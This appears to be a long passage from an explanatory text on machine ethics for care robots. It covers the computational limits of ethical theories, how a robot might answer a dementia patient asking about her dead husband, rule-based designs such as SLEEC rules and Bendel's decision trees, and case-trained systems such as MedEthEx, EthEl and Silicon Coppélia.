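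**Consequentialist ethics** judges actions by their outcomes, and its best-known form, utilitarianism, looks for the best total outcome. Stenseke begins with an unrealistically easy version, in which the machine can instantly learn the value of any action or plan. Choosing the best single action is then simple, even if the machine has to add up several values such as pleasure and fairness. But one action can change the value of another. A painkiller and a sleeping tablet might each help a patient but be dangerous together, and a painkiller is more useful before a difficult lift than after it. To be sure of finding the best plan, the machine has to check every combination of actions in every order. The table applies Stenseke's formulas to robots with 4, 10 and 20 possible actions, none of which they can repeat.

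| Possible actions | Plans of one action | Plans of one or two actions, ignoring order | Plans of any length, ignoring order | Plans of any length, counting each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

Real robots also have to predict what their actions will do. One common method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with probabilities attached. No known method calculates exact probabilities quickly for all such networks, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even approximate answers can take impractically long to calculate. The calculation is quick if each event influences only the next, but a patient's pain, sleep, mood and appetite may all influence one another. An engineer could simplify the diagram to get a faster answer, but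 that answer might be wrong for the actual patient.

Stenseke also discusses a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children nobody is watching misbehave. A robot that looks after eight patients at night has a similar problem, because seven of them may get worse while it attends to one. In general, it is intractable to compute the best way to divide its attention, or even a schedule guaranteed to come close.

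**Duty-based ethics** looks easier, since a machine can check an act against a rule without predicting all its consequences. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues (2020), who studied how to check whether a plan is morally permissible. They found that the time needed for a duty-based test grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian test belonged to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

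But someone has to supply the rules and work out what they mean. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" largely means not hitting anyone. A social robot can hurt people in many other ways, including by what it tells them. The easiest way to obey the rule is to do nothing, but in care, doing nothing can also be harmful. Stenseke also considers a version of the golden rule in which the machine checks how each action affects other people's preferences. With 10 actions, 12 preferences and 5 people, that takes only 600 checks. A computer could do these almost instantly, but it would first need to know what all five people wanted and how each action would affect them.

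An earlier analysis, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, placed consequentialism and duty-based ethics in equivalent complexity classes. This differs from Lindner's result because the two analyses consider different tasks. Stenseke likewise warns against calling either theory simpler without specifying exactly what the machine has to do.

**Virtue ethics** is about good character and the practical wisdom that people gain from experience. Stenseke does not try to reduce character to a formula. He analyses only learning, which any virtuous agent needs. A mathematical result known as the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method performs well on every possible task. A learner therefore has to assume something about the kinds of rule it might find, and the number of examples it needs depends heavily on that assumption. Stenseke gives a standard formula:

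n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

Here H is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm. With n examples, the learner has at least a 1 − δ chance of finding a rule that is wrong in at most a share ε of cases. If the engineer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the robot will be wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases, ε and δ are both 0.05. If each of the 20 features can only be required, forbidden or irrelevant, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, candidate rules, and 500 examples are enough. If any pattern of answers across the 1,048,576 situations is possible, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples.

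The smaller figure shows how much regularity helps, but it holds only if one of the candidate rules is right, the examples resemble the cases the robot will meet, and somebody has labelled the examples correctly. The last condition fails where people disagree about the answers. A robot also cannot safely get its examples by experimenting on patients.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, given widely held assumptions about computation. But his results mostly concern the hardest cases and the best possible answers, and they apply to people as well. A nurse deciding what to do for a restless patient dismisses most possible plans without thinking and chooses a sensible one. Bendel wrote that people would expect correct decisions from a robot with moral skills, and a decision can be correct without being the best possible one. For a care robot with a few reasonable options,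 computation is probably the least serious of the five difficulties.

### "When is Peter coming?"

A computer can compare possible replies in an instant, but this does not make it easy to choose between them. For example, a woman with dementia might ask her companion robot when her husband is coming, although he died six years ago. The robot could tell her that he died, say that he will be there soon, change the subject, or say that it is only a machine.

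Telling her the truth treats her as an adult with a right to know the facts of her own life. If she half remembers her husband's death, she might be relieved to have someone confirm it. But she may hear it as news. She would then grieve for him again, with only a machine for company, and an hour later she might have forgotten what the robot said but still be distressed. If she asks every afternoon, a robot that always tells the truth could put her through this each time.

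"He'll be here soon" would probably calm her faster, but she might refuse supper until he arrived. If she remembered that evening that he was dead, she would know the robot had lied. One carer told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that carers sometimes avoid the truth to reduce stress. That carer can judge each person on each occasion, but a manufacturer that programs the lie into a robot decides for thousands of people it has never met.

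"I am only a machine" would be an honest reply, but Bendel's worry that such reminders may frustrate patients is plausible here. The woman asked about her husband, and the reply is about the robot. She still would not know when he is coming, and she might also wonder who has been talking to her. The reply would make more sense if she had mistaken the robot for Peter, because it would correct an error the robot had helped to cause. The robot therefore has a reason to say it when she is confused about the robot, but not to repeat it as a disclaimer.

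Diversion avoids both hurting her and lying to her. The robot could say, "You're thinking about Peter. What did you two do in the evenings?" This is honest and lets her talk about someone she misses. Offering her a biscuit would also divert her, but it would ignore what she had said. Even the question about Peter can become evasive. If she answers, "Yes, but when is he coming?", a second question about their evenings would suggest that the robot was not listening.

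The robot may also be missing facts that would change the answer. The woman's son might be called Peter too and visit on Thursdays, so there may be a true answer she would be glad to hear. She might be asking because her husband always came home at five, or because the dark frightens her, and the robot may not be able to tell which from her voice. Her daughter might want nobody ever to lie to her mother, while her son might think the truth is cruel. The woman herself might have said years ago that she would always rather know.

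A reasonable default is for the robot to ask her about Peter first and listen to what she wants. It should not say he is coming, since it can often comfort her without saying this. Her family and carers can tell it her son's name, her earlier wishes and the answers that have upset her before. Knowing these in advance will probably help the robot more than another general rule. But if she asks outright whether Peter is dead, changing the subject would deceive her almost as surely as lying. The robot should then tell her gently and call someone who can sit with her.

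## How far can a few fixed rules take a medical robot?

The advice for the robot whose owner asks about Peter is already a short list of rules. An engineer could program something close to it, and it would probably often be good enough. Bendel thinks very simple moral machines are often the right choice. How often they are depends on how much of a patient's day a few rules can cover without doing harm.

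### A vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds

Bendel's *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* classes a moral machine as simple if it follows a few fixed rules or compares what it observes with cases in its memory. A complex moral machine has to handle a large number of morally charged situations. Narrowing the task can turn a complex machine into a simple one. A self-driving car that had to choose which of two pedestrians to hit would be complex, but one that brakes for every person and makes distinctions only between animals could count as simple.

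Bendel draws the rules as a decision tree. Each node is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it an animal?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a final action the machine can carry out. Annotations on the nodes give the reasons for asking each question. Bendel requires moral reasons and also allows reasons of cost or safe operation.

Bendel's example for the home is LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds and some other small animals. The decision tree in *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) starts with vacuuming, and the robot then checks whether anything is in the way. If nothing is, it carries on. If something is, a colour sensor can look for red or yellow, pattern recognition can measure the dots on the wings, and image recognition can identify the whole animal. Bendel wants to combine these methods because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots. If the object is an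 animal, the robot checks its size. It can ignore a cat, which is too big to suck in, but it stops for a ladybird and, if necessary, tells its owner.

The design is based on the moral assumption that people should not hurt animals, especially harmless and useful ones. Bendel calls his assumptions "crude and simple" and does not expect everyone to share them. The robot makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies because some people vacuum to get rid of them, and he admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. He thinks the contradiction is tolerable because buyers can choose a machine that suits their own morality. In early 2017 his university advertised a student project to build a prototype, so the paper presents a design without test results.

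GOODBOT, a chatbot from the same university, is closer to healthcare, although it has no body. Bendel noted that most chatbots of the time would respond inadequately to someone who announced a suicide plan. A US Army chatbot called SGT STAR gave the number of the national suicide prevention line. GOODBOT can use the computer's network address to find the number for the user's own country, and it escalates through several levels before handing over to a person. A fixed rule works fairly well here because offering a helpline is rarely wrong. But the chatbot still has to recognise the plan, and a man who writes that he won't need his tablets after Friday may not trigger the rule.

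Bendel suggests 10 to 20 nodes per decision tree, partly because that many fit on a screen. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions has at most 21 endpoints for about a million combinations of answers, so many different situations must lead to the same action. This hardly matters for a robot vacuum cleaner, which should keep cleaning in nearly every situation, but in nursing, two patients at the same endpoint might need very different care.

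### "When", "then" and "unless"

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for writing longer rules with exceptions. They call these SLEEC rules, for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) begin with broad principles such as dignity and ask what each would require of a particular robot. Dignity might mean addressing a patient as "Doctor" or "Rabbi", or letting her make her own tea. The team then looks for concerns and conflicts, with help from the people the robot would affect, and refines the rules. They do not expect this process to be mechanical, because applying a principle always takes judgement. They also expect the robot's designers to supply empathy, and do not try to build it into the robot.

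*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example rule for a healthcare robot, with two exceptions. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. Such exceptions are called defeaters.

The word "unless" is less clear than it looks. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translated such rules into precise logic so that standard reasoning software could apply them, but research groups still differ over how a chain of exceptions works. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One of them covers a patient who is not exercising:

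- The robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest.
- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages them.
- Unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen what they would like to do.
- Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' program, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also hold. A patient who has finished every repetition and now has a painful knee would therefore see the next exercise a minute later. They chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they want other parts of the robot's software to deal with severe problems. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outermost exception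 that applies. Under that definition, the same rule would make the robot suspend the session and call the nurse, so a hospital could approve the rule's wording without knowing what the robot would do.

### How software finds conflicts and gaps

Once the rules are written precisely, software can check them for problems before the robot is used with a patient. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this with ALMI, a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall. One of its rules requires a call to emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if the user is on the floor, but forbids calling for four minutes if the user does not agree to it.

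Suppose a woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. The checking software finds this conflict by working through the possible sequences of events. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can wait until it ends and still report the smoke in time.

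This repair removes the contradiction but also changes how the robot treats a refusal. If a woman has slipped, feels fine and does not want an ambulance, the robot would respect her wish for one minute instead of four, even with no smoke in the house. An exception for fire would solve the problem without weakening her refusal. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe the robot in operation.

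The checks also found a more dangerous fault. The original rule would have stopped the robot from calling help for an unconscious user, who needs it most but cannot agree to it. The revised rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore has to be able to tell whether the user is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction.

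Another tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), checks for two kinds of conflict between rules, redundant rules, rules that forbid too much, and rules that fail to prevent harm. Its developers tried it in a preliminary study with eight stakeholders. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) used the tool on a system that monitors patients' vital signs. If a patient being monitored outdoors restricts their consent to tracking, the new consent forbids what the monitoring goal requires, and the controller cannot proceed. People then have to understand and resolve the conflict, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help them.

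Software can also compare the rules with the robot's design, which can reveal faults before the robot is used in someone's home. In one example from Calinescu and colleagues, the engineers had prioritized finishing the current task. The checker produced a sequence in which ALMI was fetching ingredients when the user fell, took too long to abandon the task, and called for help after the four minutes had passed.

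The checks for harmful gaps, however, depend on people listing the harmful behaviours that the rules should prevent and the useful ones that they should allow. If nobody thinks of unconscious users, the rules can pass every check and still let the robot leave one on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is difficult to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and list this as an open problem.

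### A governor for conversations

The roboticists Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin proposed a robot that uses fixed rules to mediate between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a carer. Parkinson's can stiffen the face, so a patient who is interested or grateful may look bored or cold, and the carer may react badly. The robot sits with them, and a separate part of its software, the "ethical governor", compares what the robot observes with rules about acceptable behaviour. If one person shouts at the other, for example, the robot can step in and try to calm them down.

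Arkin first developed the governor for military robots. As Sivill explains in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (2019), it evaluates an action before the robot carries it out and checks that it is not in a predefined set of unethical outcomes. The version for patients and carers has a harder job, because it has to judge what people are doing to each other as well as restrain the robot. A raised voice is easy to detect but can mean several things. A wife may be shouting because she is angry, or because her husband isn't wearing his hearing aid. If she is only trying to be heard, a robot that asked her to calm down would insult her.

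### What fixed rules do well

A fixed rule always produces the same response when the robot's sensors report the same facts. De Sanctis and colleagues tested this in 750 simulated cases, giving random values to the conditions in their nine rules and working out beforehand what the robot ought to do. The program chose the expected response every time. On average, the instruction reached the robot 76 milliseconds after the conditions changed, which is fast enough for conversation.

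Larger sets of rules take longer to process, but not prohibitively so. In tests with up to 1,200 clauses, the rule engine took about four times as long when the number of clauses doubled. The sets that engineers have written for care robots have far fewer than 1,200 clauses.

These results show that the program obeys its rules, but not that the rules are good for patients, because the expected answers came from the same rules. To judge the rules' content, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts who had all published on SLEEC methods. They found the rules generally clear and correct after some changes, but a nurse or a patient might have raised different objections. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, using a prototype that did not yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

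People can at least read the rules and make those objections. De Sanctis and colleagues list in a table the principles that each clause supports and those it sacrifices. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they cannot eat now, unless their blood sugar is low, in which case it brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. The table lists this rule as preventing harm but sacrificing dignity and autonomy. Moor, who would leave meals to the patient, would probably say that it sacrifices too much. The hospital could then change one line and leave the rest of the software alone.

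Written rules also make it clear who decided what the robot should do. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025), a care robot has to give medicine to someone who may not want it, and the right course depends partly on how critical the medicine is. Townsend and colleagues state that people make this choice in advance and the robot only carries it out. They suggest that these people choose as if they didn't know whether they would be the patient. If the robot later does something terrible, an investigator can look up the rule, find out who approved it and check whether the robot followed it.

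### One rule with more and more exceptions

The curtain rule shows where this approach starts to fail. In this example, a man in a care home asks the robot to open his curtains. The exceptions for undress and distress come from the published rule, and the later ones are invented. Each exception fixes the case that went wrong in the row above.

| Exception added | What the robot now does | What still goes wrong |
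|---|---|---|
| None | It opens the curtains when he asks | He is undressed, and the window faces the street |
| He is undressed | It leaves them closed and explains why | He panics in the dark room |
| He is highly distressed | It opens them | Visitors are standing just outside |
| There are people outside | It leaves them closed and calls a carer | The only person outside is his wife, and he wants to see her |
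| Only his wife is outside | It opens them | Since his operation, he has not wanted her to see the wound |

These exceptions are all reasonable, and a computer could apply them almost instantly, but each one requires the robot to know something else. It has to look at the man to find out whether he is undressed, and looking already takes away some of the privacy the rule is meant to protect. It has to identify faces through a window to recognise his wife. It cannot see how he feels about his wound, so somebody has to tell it.

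The engineer also has to choose how much distress counts as "highly distressed", and that threshold determines how much panic the man must endure before the robot gives up his privacy. Fuzzy logic allows a condition to be partly true, but someone still has to decide how much distress justifies a given loss of privacy. Some researchers therefore try to learn such weights from cases instead of adding more exceptions.

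Suppose the man is fully dressed but shares the room with another patient, whom a nurse is washing. The robot should probably not open the curtains, but this exception has no good place in the chain. If an exception counts only when all the earlier ones hold, adding it at the end has no effect, because the man is dressed. If the outermost exception that applies always takes precedence, the new one overrides everything else, including his panic. The engineer could write a separate rule against opening the curtains while anyone is being washed, but it would conflict with the first rule whenever the man was undressed and highly distressed. Checking software would find the conflict, and the team would have to decide whose dignity or distress came first. A nurse would draw the screen around the other bed and then open the curtains. She would not have to rank the two patients, because she could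 use the screen, which neither rule mentions.

One could replace the whole chain with a rule that states its purpose, which is to keep people from seeing the man in a state he would not want them to see. This rule is shorter and covers his wife, the visitors and the wound. But to follow it, the robot would have to judge what he would want, which is one of the moral skills the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Bendel's annotations do not solve this problem, because they record a question's purpose for the developer, while the machine only follows the branches.

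People seem to use this kind of understanding when they decide that someone may break a rule. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (*Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2024), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about people who wanted to cut in line in different places and for different reasons. The participants accepted some breaches and rejected others. The researchers proposed a model in which people use the facts of a case to evaluate it, for example by considering who would benefit and who would lose, before they reach a judgement. The study was about a minor offence committed by people, so it doesn't show what patients would accept from a robot. But if people judge even queue-jumping this way, a list of permitted exceptions will probably leave out cases that they find obvious.

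A robot could call a person whenever none of its fixed rules fits, so that the rules need not cover everything. This would prevent many mistakes, but it would not help in any row of the table, because a rule fit each time. The robot opened or closed the curtains as instructed and had no indication of a problem. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they treat a robot as respecting ethics when none of its rules is triggered. They acknowledge that if the rules are incomplete, the robot can act unacceptably with nothing to correct it.

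### When is a simple moral machine enough?

A few rules can be enough when the task is narrow and the robot's sensors can reliably detect the facts that matter. A robot that carries medicines might need to identify the right patient, keep the drawer locked on the way, and avoid mentioning its contents in front of visitors. If it cannot identify the patient, it can keep the drawer closed and call a nurse. Stretch 4's bathroom rule for washing prompts is also good because it requires little more than the patient's location.

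The consequences of stopping also matter. If LADYBIRD stops for a piece of pizza, the floor stays dirty. But a robot carrying a patient from bed to wheelchair cannot stop halfway and wait for instructions, and one that stops talking may leave a frightened person alone. Advice to call someone helps only if someone answers in time, as the case of the man who needed morphine at two in the morning shows. Simple machines are therefore safer on a staffed ward than in a house where the nearest relative lives an hour away.

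Bendel argues that moral machines don't always need an ethics that everyone shares, because in the home and garden the owner's morality is often enough. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, and it could extend to a patient who lives alone and chooses when a robot may enter her bedroom. But the owner's morality is not enough in a shared ward, or in a home where a daughter buys the robot and her mother has to live with it, and the people affected there should be able to see the rules and change them.

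A companion robot for someone with dementia meets few of these conditions. It spends whole days with one person, has to infer much of what matters, and often has nobody nearby to call. It should still have some fixed rules, such as never opening the medicine drawer without permission and calling for help when its owner falls and does not respond. But it could not learn from such rules that the woman asking for Peter has a son of the same name who visits on Thursdays.

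## Can a robot weigh duties against each other?

An engineer could collect cases in which experts agree on the answer and have a program infer from them how the duties combine, rather than adding more exceptions to the curtain rule. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, started doing this in the mid-2000s.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the team's first program, JEREMY, which considered only pleasure. The user estimated how pleasant an action's result would be for each person affected and how likely that result was. The program multiplied the two figures for each person and added up the products. The arithmetic was easy, but the team objected that utilitarianism, the theory behind it, could justify killing one person to save five.

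They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it in a given case. He listed seven, including keeping promises, returning favours and not harming others. Ross offers only intuition for resolving conflicts between duties, and the team objected that this lets people favour whichever duty suits them. They hoped a program could find a method for deciding which duty should prevail.

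### A principle from four cases

The program they built, MedEthEx, advises on a single question. A competent adult has rejected a treatment that a doctor or nurse recommended. Should the professional try again to change the patient's mind, or accept the decision? The program considers three of the four principles of medical ethics and leaves out justice. It learns in four steps:

1. An ethicist chooses cases with an agreed answer. The team took its verdicts from *Deciding for Others*, a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from its own ethicist.
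2. The ethicist scores both options on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.
3. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one.
4. It then looks for conditions that fit all the right verdicts and none of the wrong ones, which it gets by swapping the two options.

The fourth step uses inductive logic programming. The program starts with the absurd assumption that every action is better than every other, then adds conditions until it no longer gives wrong verdicts. Four cases were enough to train it. The last three columns show the differences from step 3.

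| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
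| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Under the principle the program found, a professional should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands it and makes it without outside pressure or inner obstacles such as pain and irrational fear.

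These scores allow only 18 cases. Refusing can lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm, the patient can lose no benefit, some or a lot, and the refusal can be fully autonomous or not. The Andersons report that the principle also gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases and that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated the principle before.

### One refusal in numbers

Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure an infection that would otherwise probably kill him. His brother died soon after taking a tablet, and he now believes that any medicine will kill him too. The team's definitions give the following scores.

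| Option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Try again minus accept | +4 | +4 | −2 |

The published principle has four clauses. An option is preferable if its differences reach all three minimums in at least one row.

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
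| 3 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | +3 | −2 |

No difference can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 excludes nothing. Trying again satisfies the third and fourth clauses. Accepting has the opposite differences, −4, −4 and +2, and satisfies none of the clauses. The program therefore advises the doctor to try again.

If the man instead refuses on religious grounds, accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy rather than +1. The difference for trying again falls to −3, which is too low to satisfy any clause, while accepting his refusal now satisfies the first clause. A one-point change in one score therefore switches the advice from talking to the man again to letting him die.

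A computer can apply the principle almost instantly. Each of the three differences has nine possible values, from −4 to +4, so there are only 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 profiles. Stenseke's problems of runaway computation do not arise, because a person has already reduced the patient's situation to three numbers. To do that, someone had to decide that the man's belief is a fear and not a conviction, that the infection will probably kill him, and that the drug will work. MedEthEx asks the user questions to help with the scoring, but the user still has to judge the patient's state well enough to answer them and to choose between a 1 and a 2.

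The team also considered giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, but decided that this could not express how the duties are related. Their own principle proves them right:

- If a refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm is enough to justify trying again, even with no other benefit at stake. The differences are then 2 for non-maleficence and −2 for autonomy, so non-maleficence must weigh more than autonomy.
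- If a refusal is fully autonomous, even severe harm is not enough. The differences are then 4 and −3, so four units of non-maleficence must weigh less than three units of autonomy.

No pair of weights can satisfy both requirements. In effect, a fully autonomous refusal is a veto, and the program weighs the duties only when the patient's autonomy is in doubt.

The principle is less reliable outside the 18 cases, in which treatment can help the patient but never harm him. The man who begged a robot nurse for more morphine wanted a drug that could relieve his pain or stop his breathing. Giving it might score −2 for non-maleficence, +2 for beneficence and +1 for autonomy, since his pain keeps the request from being fully autonomous. Withholding it would then score +2, −2 and −1. Giving the drug would satisfy the fourth clause and withholding it would satisfy the third, so the principle would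 rank each option above the other. The team trained the program only on refusals and expected to refine the principle when it failed on new cases, but the robot would have to answer the man that night, before anyone could refine it.

### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx left the decision to a person. The Andersons' next program, EthEl, used the same principle to decide when to remind a patient about medicine and when to notify a supervisor. Notifying the supervisor replaced MedEthEx's option of trying again. The Andersons describe running EthEl on Nao, a small humanoid robot, in their chapter in the collection by van Rysewyk and Pontier. The robot could walk to the patient with the medicine, hold a conversation and email the supervisor. They believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

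In the chapter's hypothetical example, EthEl works in an assisted living home. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his tablet later. Little is at stake yet, so the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the dose. When he ignores the robot, it explains why it can't accept another delay and then fetches a nurse. In a different example from the trade site AZoRobotics, the robot backs off because the drug is only a painkiller. The two examples are consistent only if somebody has decided how much pain counts as harm.

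EthEl would also need to determine why the resident refuses. It can never notify anyone about a refusal it scores as fully autonomous, however serious the harm, but if it never gives that score, it will report people who have carefully decided against a drug.

The Andersons later stopped choosing the duties in advance. Their program GenEth prompts an ethicist to enter a dilemma, the better action and the feature that makes it better, and then a case with the opposite verdict. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the program needs another duty or a finer scale. This is a useful way to discover that a list of duties is incomplete, provided the ethicist thinks of a case that exposes the gap.

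In slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017), the list for a later robot has grown to seven duties, including keeping its commitments, staying ready for use and preventing a patient from remaining immobile for too long. The robot has six possible actions: charging, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying and looking for a task. It uses the principle to compare them and pick the best. The principle therefore also determines when the robot recharges, which the Andersons consider an ethical matter too, because a robot with a flat battery cannot help anyone.

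In one example from the slides, reminding scores +1 for keeping commitments, while notifying scores −1 for commitments and −2 for autonomy, so the robot reminds the patient.

The scores depend on ten perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". If each is either true or false, the robot can distinguish at most 1,024 situations. It registers the same "refused medication" whether the patient is distracted, is frightened or has made up his mind, although the principle from MedEthEx depends on that difference.

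Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried the approach on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another. The Andersons would not let a machine decide where ethicists disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it would leave the robot without guidance if the children of a woman with dementia disagree about what it should say when she asks for her dead husband.

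### Would a utilitarian program give the same answers?

Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas, philosophers at North Carolina State University, doubt that a robot needs several duties. In the same collection, they defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. In this theory, only happiness is good in itself, and any option that is good enough is acceptable, even if it isn't the best.

HedonMed is an imaginary program that reminds an elderly patient, Edith, to take her medicine. It starts with values that lead to much the same decisions as EthEl's. Feeling in control makes Edith happier, so HedonMed leaves her alone when a missed dose would do little harm. As the danger grows, a reminder becomes worth the annoyance. A robot could therefore do what EthEl does with no duty except to produce enough happiness.

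Comstock and Lucas also accuse the Andersons of assuming what they need to prove. The Andersons favour prima facie duties partly because these duties allow necessary exceptions. But a moral theory is supposed to provide the basis for judging which exceptions are justified, Comstock and Lucas argue, so the Andersons cannot use the usual exceptions as evidence for theirs.

Their comparison with EthEl is weaker than it looks, because they describe EthEl as adding up its scores, and its published principle does not. They give "do not remind" +2 for autonomy. If that score stays the same, a robot following the published principle would never remind Edith, however ill she became, while a robot that added up the scores eventually would.

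The team's reasons for giving up on JEREMY suggest how the Andersons would answer. Two theories can give the same answer about Edith's tablets but different answers about the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. Asking him again might cause him a few unpleasant minutes, while his death would deprive him of years of happiness. A program that counted only happiness would probably keep asking, unless it placed an enormous value on being left alone. Under the Andersons' principle, the doctor should stop because the decision belongs to the patient.

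Comstock and Lucas could reply that patients are happier overall when doctors accept their refusals. They let HedonMed follow everyday moral rules when it lacks the time or information to calculate, but it could override those rules once it knew enough. They add that it would have a decisive reason to withhold a verdict so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch HedonMed off. This is a serious flaw in an adviser, because its users would need to see that verdict more than any other.

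HedonMed was only a proposal, and Comstock and Lucas said it required technology that did not yet exist. Their objection still shows that a sensible decision about medicine does not reveal which moral theory produced it, or whether the program would make sensible decisions in other situations. Replacing the theory also does not solve the scoring problem, because HedonMed would have to measure how much Edith minds the reminder, which is no easier than measuring her autonomy.

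### What do six matches prove?

Silicon Coppélia, a program that models emotions and decisions, combines several moral theories. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) gave it three moral goals: autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, in descending order of weight. The program stores a number between −1 and 1, called a belief, for how well each option serves each goal. To score an option, it multiplies each belief by the goal's weight and adds up the results. The goals are duties, as in deontology, while the adding up is closer to utilitarianism. Van Rysewyk and Pontier count reasoning from earlier cases as another part of the combination.

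They report that the program matched human medical professionals in all six simulated cases. The option with the higher total wins.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Total for trying again | Total for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of an irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.80 |
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of religious beliefs | 0.76 | 1.70 |
| An antibiotic against mild complications, because of religious beliefs | 0.13 | 2.37 |
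| A medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chemotherapy, because he denies having cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Surgery on a facial growth, because he is resigned to rejection | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The answers attributed to "medical professionals" came from Buchanan and Brock's book, not from doctors or nurses making decisions about these patients. Pontier and Hoorn more accurately describe the result as a match with expert ethicists. Four of the cases are the ones that trained MedEthEx, and Silicon Coppélia's weights follow the order of importance in the principle that MedEthEx had learned from them.

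Even so, the weights alone would have failed in the second case. Accepting the man's decision would have scored −0.3, so the program would have kept pressing him to act against his religion. It passed because the programmers had added a veto, which fixed weights cannot produce. Under this rule, a fully autonomous decision always stands, and applying it raised the total by two points.

Six correct answers out of six would be a modest result even with new cases. Coin tosses would achieve this once in 64 attempts, and a program that was right 60% of the time would do so about once in 21. A slightly lower weight for beneficence would also have reversed the decision about the facial surgery.

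The published totals also show how Silicon Coppélia would decide a case that was not in the test. Suppose a woman refuses a tablet because of a false rumour, and the tablet would prevent some harm but bring her no other benefit. Silicon Coppélia would accept her refusal by a small margin, while the Andersons' principle would have the doctor try again. The two programs therefore agree on all six published cases but disagree on this one, which is also among the 18 simple cases that the principle covers. The six matches show that Silicon Coppélia can reproduce a small set of textbook answers once someone has supplied the scores and the veto, but they are little evidence of how it would treat patients whose cases are not in the textbook.

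### Agents, deeds and consequences

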